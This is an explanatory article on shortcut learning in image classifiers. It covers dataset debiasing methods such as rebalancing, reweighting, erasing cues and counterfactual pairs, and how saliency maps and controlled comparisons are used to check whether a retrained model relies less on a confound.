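# Dataset debiasing against shortcut learning, and how saliency maps are used to check it

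## Shortcuts, confounded training data and saliency maps

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model relies on a cue that merely correlates with the right answer in the training data. Dataset debiasing tries to prevent this by changing the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. Researchers often use saliency maps to check whether this worked. These are images that mark the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output.

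In a simple example from *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to tell dogs from cats using 9,600 photographs, half of each animal. Before training, they stamped a pale, see-through watermark near the top of 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. Answering "dog" whenever the watermark appeared and "cat" otherwise would be right 80% of the time. Rewarding correct answers during training therefore encourages a network to use the watermark, and the trained network did use it.

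Clark and colleagues found the evidence by testing the network on other pictures. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example (here a dog) above a random negative one (a cat), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.92 on new pictures with the same 80/20 split of watermarks, 0.86 on pictures without watermarks, and 0.79 on pictures where half the dogs and half the cats had one. The drop is probably largest in the last set because a cat with a watermark can score higher than a dog without one, whereas no animal has the cue in the pictures without watermarks.

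Clark and colleagues also trained networks on two other versions of the same photographs: a balanced set, with the watermark on half of each class, and a cue-free set, with no watermark. The network from the balanced set scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test picture. Each of these figures is an average over 25 training runs, using five random divisions of the photographs and five seeds (random starting points for training) for each. Models that differ only in seed still come out somewhat different, so a difference between one old model and one new one may be due to chance rather than the data.

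### Shortcut, confound, reliance

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, and that a model uses in place of the intended evidence. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures with that layout, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes moved to other positions, because it had learned location. The experimenters intended it to use shape, but the training pictures could also be sorted by location or by the number of white pixels, since the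 moons were smaller.

The same authors describe a less artificial case, a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The model had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that shortcut features have no agreed formal definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a compact possible definition that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but it carries no such information once the model is in use. Shortcut learning is reliance on the spurious part. The watermark fits this definition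 if it is no longer associated with dogs in later photographs.

A confound is a property of the data that is associated with the label through some outside cause. In the dog-and-cat collection, the outside cause might be a photographer who mostly photographs dogs and watermarks his pictures. The watermark and the dogs then appear together, although neither causes the other. In medicine, the outside cause is often the place where the data came from. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* gives the example of a hospital's watermark on the electrocardiograms used to diagnose heart disease.

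Not every confound makes a harmful shortcut. Clark and colleagues describe a genetic disposition that causes both the symptoms behind a diagnosis and visible changes in a scan. A model that predicts the diagnosis from the scan relies on a confounded association, but it may well work on new patients because the underlying biology is stable, much more so than a photographer's preference for certain animals.

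Reliance, or dependence, is how much a model's output changes when somebody changes only the cue. The best-known demonstration is a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) named it after Clever Hans, a horse who was considered a scientific sensation around 1900 for supposedly doing arithmetic but was in fact watching his trainer's reactions. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. The pictures came from the photo site Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and entrants of the PASCAL competition overlooked the tags for many years.

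The classifier, a design that predates deep networks, recognised horses with excellent accuracy, but its saliency map concentrated on the corner with the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which considerably weakened the "horse" decision, and pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, which changed the answer from "car" to "horse". These edits directly measured how much the classifier relied on the tag. They also cut the tag from pictures shown to a neural network fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC, and the network's decision stayed virtually unchanged.

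### Predicting, encoding, depending

The indifferent neural network shows why it is useful to distinguish three claims that people often conflate. The claim that a cue predicts the label is about the data, the claim that a model encodes the cue is about its internal activations, and the claim that the model's output depends on the cue is about its behaviour. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

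In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied how much a network depends on a feature compared with how well that feature predicts the class. They built artificial datasets with two features, a core feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was usually less accurate. They varied how easily a network could extract the shortcut (its "availability"), for example by amplifying its signal in the input. After training, they fed each network 900 probe inputs that covered the combinations of the two features evenly, and measured how closely its decisions followed each feature. They compared the result with a statistically optimal classifier's, since some use of a less accurate feature can be right.

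When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even though the core feature predicted the label better. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of non-linear units produced it, and deeper networks showed more. In an image version, the shortcut was the colour of a circle and the core feature was the colour of a square. Making the circle larger had a similar effect on ResNet-18, a common image network. So a network's reliance on a cue does not depend only on how well the cue predicts the label. This is a problem for debiasing, because a network might keep using a conspicuous cue after its link with the label has become fairly weak.

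Researchers usually test whether a model encodes a property, such as a patient's age, with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict that property from the model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but later parts of the model may not use it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the information may be left over from earlier processing.

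In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) found that models could encode age about equally well but differ widely in how much their performance varied with patients' age. They trained models to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. In one version of the training data, patients with effusion were on average 11.2 years older than those without; in another, the researchers had removed the age difference. They also varied how strongly the models encoded age so that they could match models across the two datasets. Age could be predicted from the matched models to within roughly nine years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in the models trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

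A performance gap between age groups is not quite reliance as defined above, because nobody can change the age in an X-ray and leave the rest alone. The gap still shows that a successful probe is not enough to determine how a model behaves. To address this, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) proposes removing or changing the probed information and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

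### How a saliency map is made

An attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to a model's output. A saliency map displays these scores over the input's pixels or words, usually as a coloured overlay. Each map is specific to one model, one input and, for most methods, one class, so the same photograph can have one map for "dog" and another for "cat".

**Plain gradients.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, took its absolute value, and kept the largest value among the three colour channels. A high value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The method is very fast because it takes only one backward pass through the network, but a derivative describes only how the score responds to small changes in the input. Sundararajan,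 Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this weakness with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input receives no attribution, although setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

**Integrated Gradients.** Their own method adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there" (often a black image), to the actual input. For an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a model $F$, the score of pixel $i$ is

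$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

$\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in output. In general, the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. Because the integral is multiplied by the difference between input and baseline, a pixel that matches the baseline scores zero even if the model relies on it. With a black baseline, the saliency map can therefore highlight a white mark but never a black one.

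**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output score and hand it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j ,$$

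where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Bach and colleagues define LRP by such constraints and leave the exact rule open, which is why several variants exist. LRP-ε adds a small term to the denominator to keep it away from zero, and LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions separately. Two variants can give different maps of the same decision.

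*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero, which leaves only evidence for the class. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks used in the paper, and has to be stretched to cover the picture, so a small tag may blur into its surroundings.

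**SHAP.** *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) scores features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from a base value, the model's average output before any features are known, then reveals the features one by one and records how the expected output changes. A feature's score is the change from revealing it, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose the base value for "dog" is 0.50, the watermark alone raises it to 0.80, the animal alone raises it to 0.90, and both together raise it to 0.95. The watermark adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so it scores 0.175. The animal scores 0.275 by the same calculation, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 0.45. A photograph has too many pixels to try every order, so in practice SHAP approximates the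 scores.

Some of these methods produce signed scores. In LRP, a positive score counts as evidence for the class and a negative score as evidence against it, and *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* shows them in red and blue. Other maps, such as those of Simonyan and colleagues, keep only the score's magnitude. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, because they wanted to measure general importance rather than importance for one class. The choice affects any measurement on a map. If half the pixels of a watermark score +0.4 and the other half −0.4, their signed average is zero and their absolute average is 0.4.

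### From a fainter map to a verdict

Dataset debiasing changes the training examples or their weights to weaken the association between a cue and the label, for example by adding examples, dropping them, or editing the cue out. To check the effect with saliency maps, researchers train one model on the confounded data and another on the changed data, then compute maps for both on the same test images. If less importance falls on the cue in the second model's maps, researchers conclude that this model relies on it less.

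Selvaraju and colleagues gave an early example using a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. They trained it on the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine; 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The model reached 82% accuracy at test time, mislabelling some female doctors as nurses and some male nurses as doctors. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the model, which then scored 90% on a more balanced test set. The maps suggested what to change, and the accuracy, an indirect measure of reliance on the shortcut, indicated that the change had helped.

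Inferring from a fainter saliency map that a network relies less on a cue depends partly on the premise that training on debiased data reduces that reliance. The AUROC figures support this premise in the watermark case, since the network trained on the balanced set did about equally well with and without the logo. Experiments by Hermann and colleagues give reason to expect exceptions.

The other premise is that the saliency map shows what the model uses. Clark and colleagues dispute this, partly because attribution methods can also highlight suppressors. A suppressor is a feature that does not predict the label by itself but helps a model remove noise from features that do.

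If a retrained network's saliency maps still highlight the watermark, the network may still be using it, or the saliency method may highlight watermarks regardless of what the network uses. Maps that no longer highlight the watermark are also ambiguous, since the network may have stopped using it or the method may be failing to show that it still does. Settling the question requires a test that doesn't rely on the maps, such as pasting the watermark onto a picture of a cat and checking the network's score.

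## Changing the training data to remove a confound

Clark and colleagues knew about the watermark in their photographs because they had added it themselves. In an ordinary dataset, researchers first have to find the confound, and the easiest way is to count the pictures from each source under each label. If the records show which hospital, camera or photographer supplied each picture, a table of these counts will show whether one source supplied most of one class.

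Averaging the pictures in each class can reveal marks that nobody recorded. The watermark would appear at about 80% strength in the average dog picture and about 20% in the average cat picture, while the animals would blur because they stand in different places. Subtracting one average from the other would leave the watermark at about 60% strength. This only works for marks in a fixed position, and it can't show that one class has sharper pictures than the other, since averaging blurs both.

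### Predicting the source

Another check is to train a model to predict which dataset each picture came from. Torralba and Efros introduced this test in 2011 as "Name That Dataset". According to *Name that manufacturer* (2020), the 2011 classifier picked the right one of 12 datasets 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. The same paper reports that a later classifier matched brain scans to one of four studies with 66% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. Modern networks do much better. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports 84.7% accuracy on three huge collections of web pictures, against 33% for guessing.

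High accuracy shows that the sources differ, but not how. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found the 84.7% result odd because human experts had managed only 45.4% on the same task, while a network with only 7,000 parameters had reached 72.4%. They found that the collections' pictures had different original resolutions, and that resizing them to a common size left traces a network could detect. When they grouped the pictures by content instead, the groups matched the sources little better than chance.

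Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that source prediction greatly overstates how much these collections differ in content. But a resizing trace still matters when looking for shortcuts, because if most of the dog images came from one collection and most of the cat images from another, a network could separate them by the trace alone.

Researchers can also train a model only on a part of each picture that cannot contain the intended evidence. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) used the top left corner, 20 by 20 pixels, of every picture in a face-recognition dataset. A network trained on these background patches identified the people far better than chance.

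Contrast and sharpness are harder to isolate because they affect the whole image, including the evidence of disease. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built a detector for each. They took 46,894 chest X-rays with no abnormal findings, split them randomly in half, and altered either the contrast or the sharpness of one half. They then trained networks to tell the halves apart. Since none of the X-rays showed disease, the networks could only learn the altered property.

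The researchers then ran two tests of each detector on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, which had collected its positive and negative cases at the same hospitals over the same months. A detector should be unable to separate positive from negative cases on the original X-rays, but should separate them perfectly after the researchers altered one class. Across five network designs, AUROC on the original X-rays ranged from 0.47 to 0.56, and every detector separated the two classes perfectly after the alteration.

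Zhang and colleagues applied the detectors to COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. The sharpness detector separated positive from negative cases with an AUROC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with 0.81, although neither was trained to recognize the disease. On three other collections, they scored between 0.45 and 0.56. A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. This is strong evidence that COVIDx contains a usable shortcut, but each detector tests for only one property, which someone must already suspect.

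### Auditing a dataset before training

G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, ranks many possible confounds at once. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) described the method, which builds on an image-only version called *Data AUDIT* (2023). ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reported the method's journal publication in July 2026.

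G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. *Utility* is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, or how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. After adjustment, an attribute that always matches the label scores 1. *Detectability* measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. If the disease changes the image, a network might predict the attribute just by recognising the disease, so the researchers then train separate predictors within each label. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high.

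Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, for the task of distinguishing malignant from benign lesions. The year of collection and the height and width of the original image scored highest, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities of 0.86 to 0.89. These attributes are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. They remained detectable even though the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, which is consistent with the resizing traces in the web collections. Patient age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.11. Skin colour was easier to detect, at 0.42, but had no measurable utility.

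To find out how much a utility of only 0.05 could harm a model, the researchers added an artificial attribute that a network could always detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position, and trained models at different levels of utility. They tested each model on pictures where the attribute was paired with the wrong label. At the utility of the top ISIC attributes, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect and their association with the label seldom reverses completely.

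The audit covers only attributes that somebody has recorded. ICT&Health gives the example of two skin clinics, one of which mostly treated high-risk patients. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed rulers beside lesions. Unless the use of rulers was recorded, G-AUDIT can at best flag the clinic or the camera. A high rank does not prove that an attribute is a shortcut, because a genuine sign of disease also has high utility and detectability. A medical expert still has to judge the list. Several automated detectors in *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for medical images, also raised false alarms every time on data that contained no shortcut.

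### Collecting both classes from the same source

Once the confound is known, the most thorough remedy is to collect the data again, drawing both classes from the same sources in the same proportions. The source then carries no information about the label, and neither does any property that depends only on the source, including those nobody has thought of. This requires a record of where and when each example originated, but nobody has to mark the cue in individual images.

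The Henry Ford X-rays show the benefit of removing the confound. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on them scored 0.78 on test pictures from the same hospitals. This was much lower than the COVIDx model's 1.00, but the model did about as well on the three outside collections, scoring 0.75 to 0.79.

The main drawbacks of collecting both classes from one source are the time and access it requires. A single hospital may see too few cases of a rare disease, and adding positive cases from elsewhere brings the confound back. Confounds can also exist within one source. If doctors at the high-risk skin clinic use rulers mainly for lesions that worry them, rulers will predict cancer even in a dataset from that clinic alone.

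### Dropping or reweighting examples

When new data are out of reach, the existing examples can often be rebalanced. In the dog-and-cat collection, 3,840 of the 4,800 dogs and 960 of the 4,800 cats carry the watermark. Before looking at a picture, a dog and a cat are equally likely. Seeing the watermark then shifts the log-odds towards "dog" by

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{watermark}\mid\text{dog})}{P(\text{watermark}\mid\text{cat})}=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\ln 4\approx 1.39 .$$

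Seeing no watermark shifts them towards "cat" by the same amount. The shift is zero when the watermark is equally common in both classes.

Undersampling does this by cutting every combination of animal and watermark down to the size of the smallest, here 960 pictures. That keeps 3,840 of the 9,600 pictures and discards 60% of the data. The stronger the confound, the more data is discarded. If 99% of dogs and 1% of cats had the watermark, the smallest group would contain 48 pictures and the balanced set only 192.

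Reweighting keeps every picture but changes how much each one counts during training. The weight for a combination of cue $a$ and label $y$ is

$$w(a,y)=\frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)} .$$

Watermarked dogs make up 40% of the collection, so their weight is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625, and unmarked cats get the same. Watermarked cats and unmarked dogs make up 10% each and get a weight of 2.5. Each group then has a total weight of 2,400. Reweighting adds noise because 1,920 pictures now carry half the total weight. The weighted collection is equivalent to 6,144 equally weighted pictures by the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is considerably more than undersampling keeps.

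The other remedies change the four groups in their own ways:

| Training set | Dogs, watermark | Dogs, none | Cats, watermark | Cats, none | Shift towards "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 3,840 | 960 | 960 | 3,840 | 1.39 |
| Undersampled | 960 | 960 | 960 | 960 | 0 |
| Reweighted (total weights) | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Watermark erased | 0 | 4,800 | 0 | 4,800 | no cue left |
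| Watermark added to more cats | 3,840 | 960 | 3,840 | 960 | 0 |
| All pictures that the cue solves removed | 0 | 960 | 960 | 0 | unlimited, towards "cat" |
| Every picture in both versions | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 0 |

Undersampling and reweighting both require a label for the cue on every training picture. They don't edit the pictures, so they leave no editing marks. However, both give the rare groups more influence, along with any peculiarities those groups have. If the 960 watermarked cat pictures all came from one photographer's studio, that studio's pictures would now make up half of the cat class. Neither method can help when a group is empty, because there are no pictures to keep or reweight.

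### Erasing the cue

Erasing the watermark removes the confound if the erasure leaves no trace. If an editor blurs every watermark, the blur appears on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, as the watermark did, and a network can learn the blur instead. The safest solution is to edit every picture in the same way, for example by cropping the top strip off all 9,600. Cropping requires knowing only roughly where the watermark is, but it also removes any ears in the strip. Inpainting, which replaces the watermark with plausible background, preserves more of the picture but requires a mask for each watermark. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) automates this process with one network module that finds suspicious regions and another that repaints them.

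A network trained without the cue may also perform worse when the cue appears later. Clark and colleagues' network trained on the cue-free set scored an AUROC of 0.90 on pictures without watermarks but 0.85 on pictures with the 80/20 split. Their network trained on the balanced set did not show this drop. If watermarks will appear in use, balancing the training data is therefore a better choice than erasing the watermarks from it.

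Cropping and masking can't remove a cue that spans the whole image. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier researchers had removed everything except the lungs from COVID-19 X-rays, which got rid of the metal markers but left other shortcuts in the lung tissue.

*SilverLining*, a method presented at a computer-vision conference in 2026, addresses both local and image-wide cues. For local cues, an attention-based model scores small patches of each picture for how likely they are to contain a shortcut, and the method then masks the highest-scoring patches. For image-wide cues such as scanner noise or overall brightness, it alters the picture's frequency spectrum. By default, it keeps 95% of the original frequency content and blends in 5% from a reference picture without the shortcut. It applies the same pattern of corrections across all classes so that they do not become a new cue.

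The *Supplementary Material for SilverLining* reports a test on animal pictures in which 95% of the training data contained a shortcut and the test data contained none. When the shortcut was confined to part of the picture, ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.77, masking the shortcut reached 0.79, and SilverLining reached 0.87. SilverLining raised the score from 0.74 to 0.87 when the shortcut was in the frequency spectrum, and from 0.77 to 0.83 when both kinds were present. General-purpose augmentation helped less. CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training picture into another, reached 0.79 in all three settings. *SilverLining* reports a smaller gain, from 0.72 to 0.77, on real chest X-rays from different institutions.

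For 10,000 X-rays, the whole process took modestly longer than ordinary training, 18 minutes against 14, but needed more than twice the memory. Other models can reuse the cleaned pictures. The amount of masking matters more than the extra computation. In a pneumonia test, AUROC was 0.93 when the method masked one patch in 128. It was 0.88 at one in 512, probably because some of the shortcut remained, and 0.91 at one in 32, where masking also removed useful evidence.

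The method also needs reference pictures from the training set that are known to be free of the shortcut. The supplement is inconsistent about whether the reference comes from the same class as the picture or a different one. The choice matters because blending in material from the same class could add a new class-specific pattern.

### Adding noise where the cue is

Hair colour is harder to erase than a watermark because it has no fixed outline. In *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution*, De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens add noise to the parts of a face that reveal such an attribute. To find those parts, they train a small network to predict the attribute from a single 32-by-32 patch of a 128-by-128-pixel image. Where the network is confident, the patch must contain information about the attribute. The resulting map describes the data rather than one particular model, unlike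 a saliency map.

They tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The task was to classify faces as men or women, with 3,000 pictures of each. In one version, 2,000 of the women had blond hair and none of the men did. Undersampling and reweighting could not have fixed this set, since it contained no blond men. On a balanced test set, a network trained on the unaltered pictures was 26 percentage points less accurate for men than for women. Adding noise to the 30% of each picture most informative about blond hair cut the gap to 9 points.

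Much of that improvement came from a 12-point drop in accuracy on women, and overall accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. A nearly balanced training set of the same size gave 83% accuracy and a gap of 5 points. De Coninck and colleagues also show only the noise levels that worked best, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Noise seems a reasonable substitute only when balanced data do not exist. Adding noise requires attribute labels to train the patch network, and it can hide legitimate evidence, because the region that reveals hair colour also contains other features that help classify the face.

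### Spreading the cue over all classes

Some cues are easier to add than to remove. Stamping the watermark on 2,880 of the unmarked cat pictures would raise the share of cat pictures with the mark to 80%, the same as for dogs. No pictures would have to be discarded, and the network would learn to recognise animals with and without the mark. This method requires a copy of the cue and a record of which pictures already have it.

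An imperfect copy of the watermark can make the confound stronger. If the pasted watermark is slightly sharper than the original, the sharp version appears only on cats and the original mostly on dogs, so the two versions together predict the label better than the watermark did before. Pasting a fresh copy over every watermark would reduce this difference. Clark and colleagues avoided the problem in their balanced set by starting with photographs without watermarks.

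### Filtering out examples that the cue solves

Filtering removes pictures that a model can classify from the cue alone. Saleknia and Sabokrou describe two related methods. AFLite repeatedly discards the examples that a simple probe model predicts most easily, while REPAIR learns a weight for each example that makes the bias less useful. These methods are appealing because nobody has to label the cue. But filtering may remove a picture that is easy because it shows the dog clearly. Filtering too much can also reverse the correlation. The watermark predicts the correct label for 7,680 of the 9,600 pictures. Removing them all leaves only unmarked dogs and watermarked cats, so the watermark then predicts "cat" perfectly.

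*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) explains that the usual measures of difficulty make this worse. Networks tend to learn a simple cue before the intended evidence. Early in training, the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) is therefore low for pictures where the cue agrees with the label and high for pictures where it disagrees, however clear the main object is. As a result, a single difficulty score mostly measures whether the cue agrees with the label.

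Fazla and Hashemi use two scores instead. They first train a deliberately biased network, giving more weight after each pass to the pictures it already classifies easily. They then train a second network to learn what the first leaves unexplained. A picture's average loss in the first network measures how badly the cue predicts its label, and its average loss in the second measures how hard the object itself is to recognize. The method first selects pictures whose labels the cue predicts wrongly, then fills any remaining places with pictures whose labels it predicts correctly, drawn from the whole range of object difficulty.

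They tested the selection on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies worst. A model trained normally on all the data scored 81.2%. A model trained on the selected 10% scored 91.9%, close to the 92.7% from a subset of the same size that the researchers balanced using background labels. But average accuracy fell from 98.0% with all the data to 92.8% with the selected 10%.

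A cruder filter, which kept the 10% of pictures with the highest score on EL2N, a common measure of difficulty, was unreliable. It gave a respectable 88.1% on Waterbirds but only 28.5% on UrbanCars-B, another dataset with known shortcuts. On UrbanCars-B, training on every picture gave 66.0% and the two-score method gave 84.3%. The two-score method still assumes that the network learns the cue faster than the intended evidence, so it could miss a cue that is slow to learn.

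### Adding counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of one picture that differ only in the cue or only in the object. For the watermark, every picture appears in the training set both with and without the mark, under the same label. This doubles the set to 19,200 pictures and puts the watermark on exactly half of each class. Everything else within a pair is the same, so the watermark cannot correlate with breed or photographer.

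Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, altered training pictures in two ways to stop networks from relying on backgrounds. Some pictures kept the object and its label but had the background scrambled or replaced. Others kept the background but had the object removed, the space filled in, and the label changed to "not this class". They tested both methods on ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes with 5,045 training pictures each. When the test pictures had backgrounds from the wrong class, ordinary training gave 47.5% accuracy. Adding pictures with shuffled background pixels raised this to 53.3%, and using both kinds together raised it to 54.2%. On unaltered test pictures, the combination gave 81.2% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for ordinary training.

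The method requires a box or an outline around the object in every picture it alters. Cutting along the outline can reveal the class, because a dog-shaped hole still indicates a dog, so Chang and colleagues cut out rectangles when removing objects. Filling the hole can also leave recognisable traces, and a network may learn that pictures with these traces belong to no class, without learning anything about backgrounds.

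### Cues that nobody has listed

Balancing a known cue does not generally remove an unknown one. Suppose sofas appear in 60% of the cat pictures and 20% of the dog pictures, and within each class they are equally common with and without the watermark. A sofa then shifts the log-odds towards "cat" by ln 3, about 1.10. Undersampling or reweighting by watermark leaves both percentages unchanged, so the shift stays the same. Once the watermark no longer predicts the class, the sofa may become the easiest remaining cue to learn.

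If two cues are related, balancing one can even turn the other into a confound. For example, grass might appear in 20% of watermarked dog pictures, 80% of unmarked dog pictures, and 32% of cat pictures, whether marked or not. If 80% of the dog pictures in the original collection are watermarked, 32% of them show grass (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80%), so grass alone doesn't help predict the animal. After balancing, when half the dog pictures are watermarked, 50% of them show grass, and the presence of grass raises the log-odds of "dog" by ln(50/32), about 0.45.

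A dataset can be fully balanced for only a few cues at once. De Coninck and colleagues point out that the 40 attributes in CelebA have 2<sup>40</sup> combinations, more than a trillion, and full balance would require equal numbers of each. When they balanced training sets for one attribute, accuracy still differed by 5 to 13 points between men and women, which they say was due to the other 38 attributes.

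*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut could increase reliance on others. It also found that ImageNet, a widely used image dataset, contains a watermark shortcut that nobody had added deliberately.

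## Comparing saliency maps example by example across training sets

Researchers often compare by eye the saliency maps from before and after debiasing. *Let Samples Speak* (2025), which tests a debiasing method, shows maps that highlight the background of a Waterbirds picture for an ordinary network and the bird's body for the debiased one. Such pairs are weak evidence for the effect they illustrate, because a reader can't tell whether other pictures show the same change, or whether retraining on the same data would have changed the maps just as much. To find out, researchers need to score every map and train several networks on each training set.

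### Making the comparison fair

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose one network design, one training recipe and one set of test images, and keep them throughout.
2. Train several networks on each training set, changing only the seed.
3. Compute every map with the same attribution method, the same settings and the same class output.
4. Mark the region of interest on each test image before looking at any map.
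5. Score every map by how much importance falls inside the region.
6. For each image, average the scores over the seeds and compare the old average with the new one.

The training recipe has to stay the same because it can change the maps by itself. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network, made the maps sparser than ordinary training did. If researchers debias the data and change the recipe together, they can't tell which change made the maps cleaner. The size of the training set can also affect the maps, so if researchers undersample the dog-and-cat collection to 3,840 pictures, they should cut the confounded set to that size too, keeping the 80/20 split of watermarks.

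Repeating the training with different seeds shows how much the maps vary by chance. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) gives an extreme example, using biological measurements of corals instead of pictures. The researchers selected the features with the highest gradient saliency, then repeated the training with other seeds. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected from random selection and 1 is perfect agreement, the selections scored between 0.00 and 0.06. Networks that shared a seed but trained on different samples agreed somewhat more, at 0.13 to 0.30. The maps should vary much less for an image network trained on thousands of pictures, but measuring how much less requires training it several times. The result also suggests giving the old and new networks matching seeds, so that each pair starts from the same weights.

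Changing the attribution method can alter a saliency map more than changing the training does. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) applied two attribution methods to the same pair of networks, which had been trained differently. One method gave smooth maps and the other gave speckled ones, while the differences between the two networks' maps were subtle.

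The choice of class output also matters. Many tools explain whichever class the network predicts, so if the old network predicts "dog" and the new one "cat", the two maps explain different outputs. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes a less obvious problem in skin lesion classifiers whose training pictures had colourful patches beside benign lesions. After debiasing with a penalty during training, the map for the "malignant" output still gave the patch a negative score, so the patch counted as evidence against cancer. A network trained on rebalanced data could behave the same way. Anyone who looks only at the "benign" map, or keeps only positive scores, could miss this. Mapping both outputs, or the difference between the two class scores, avoids the problem.

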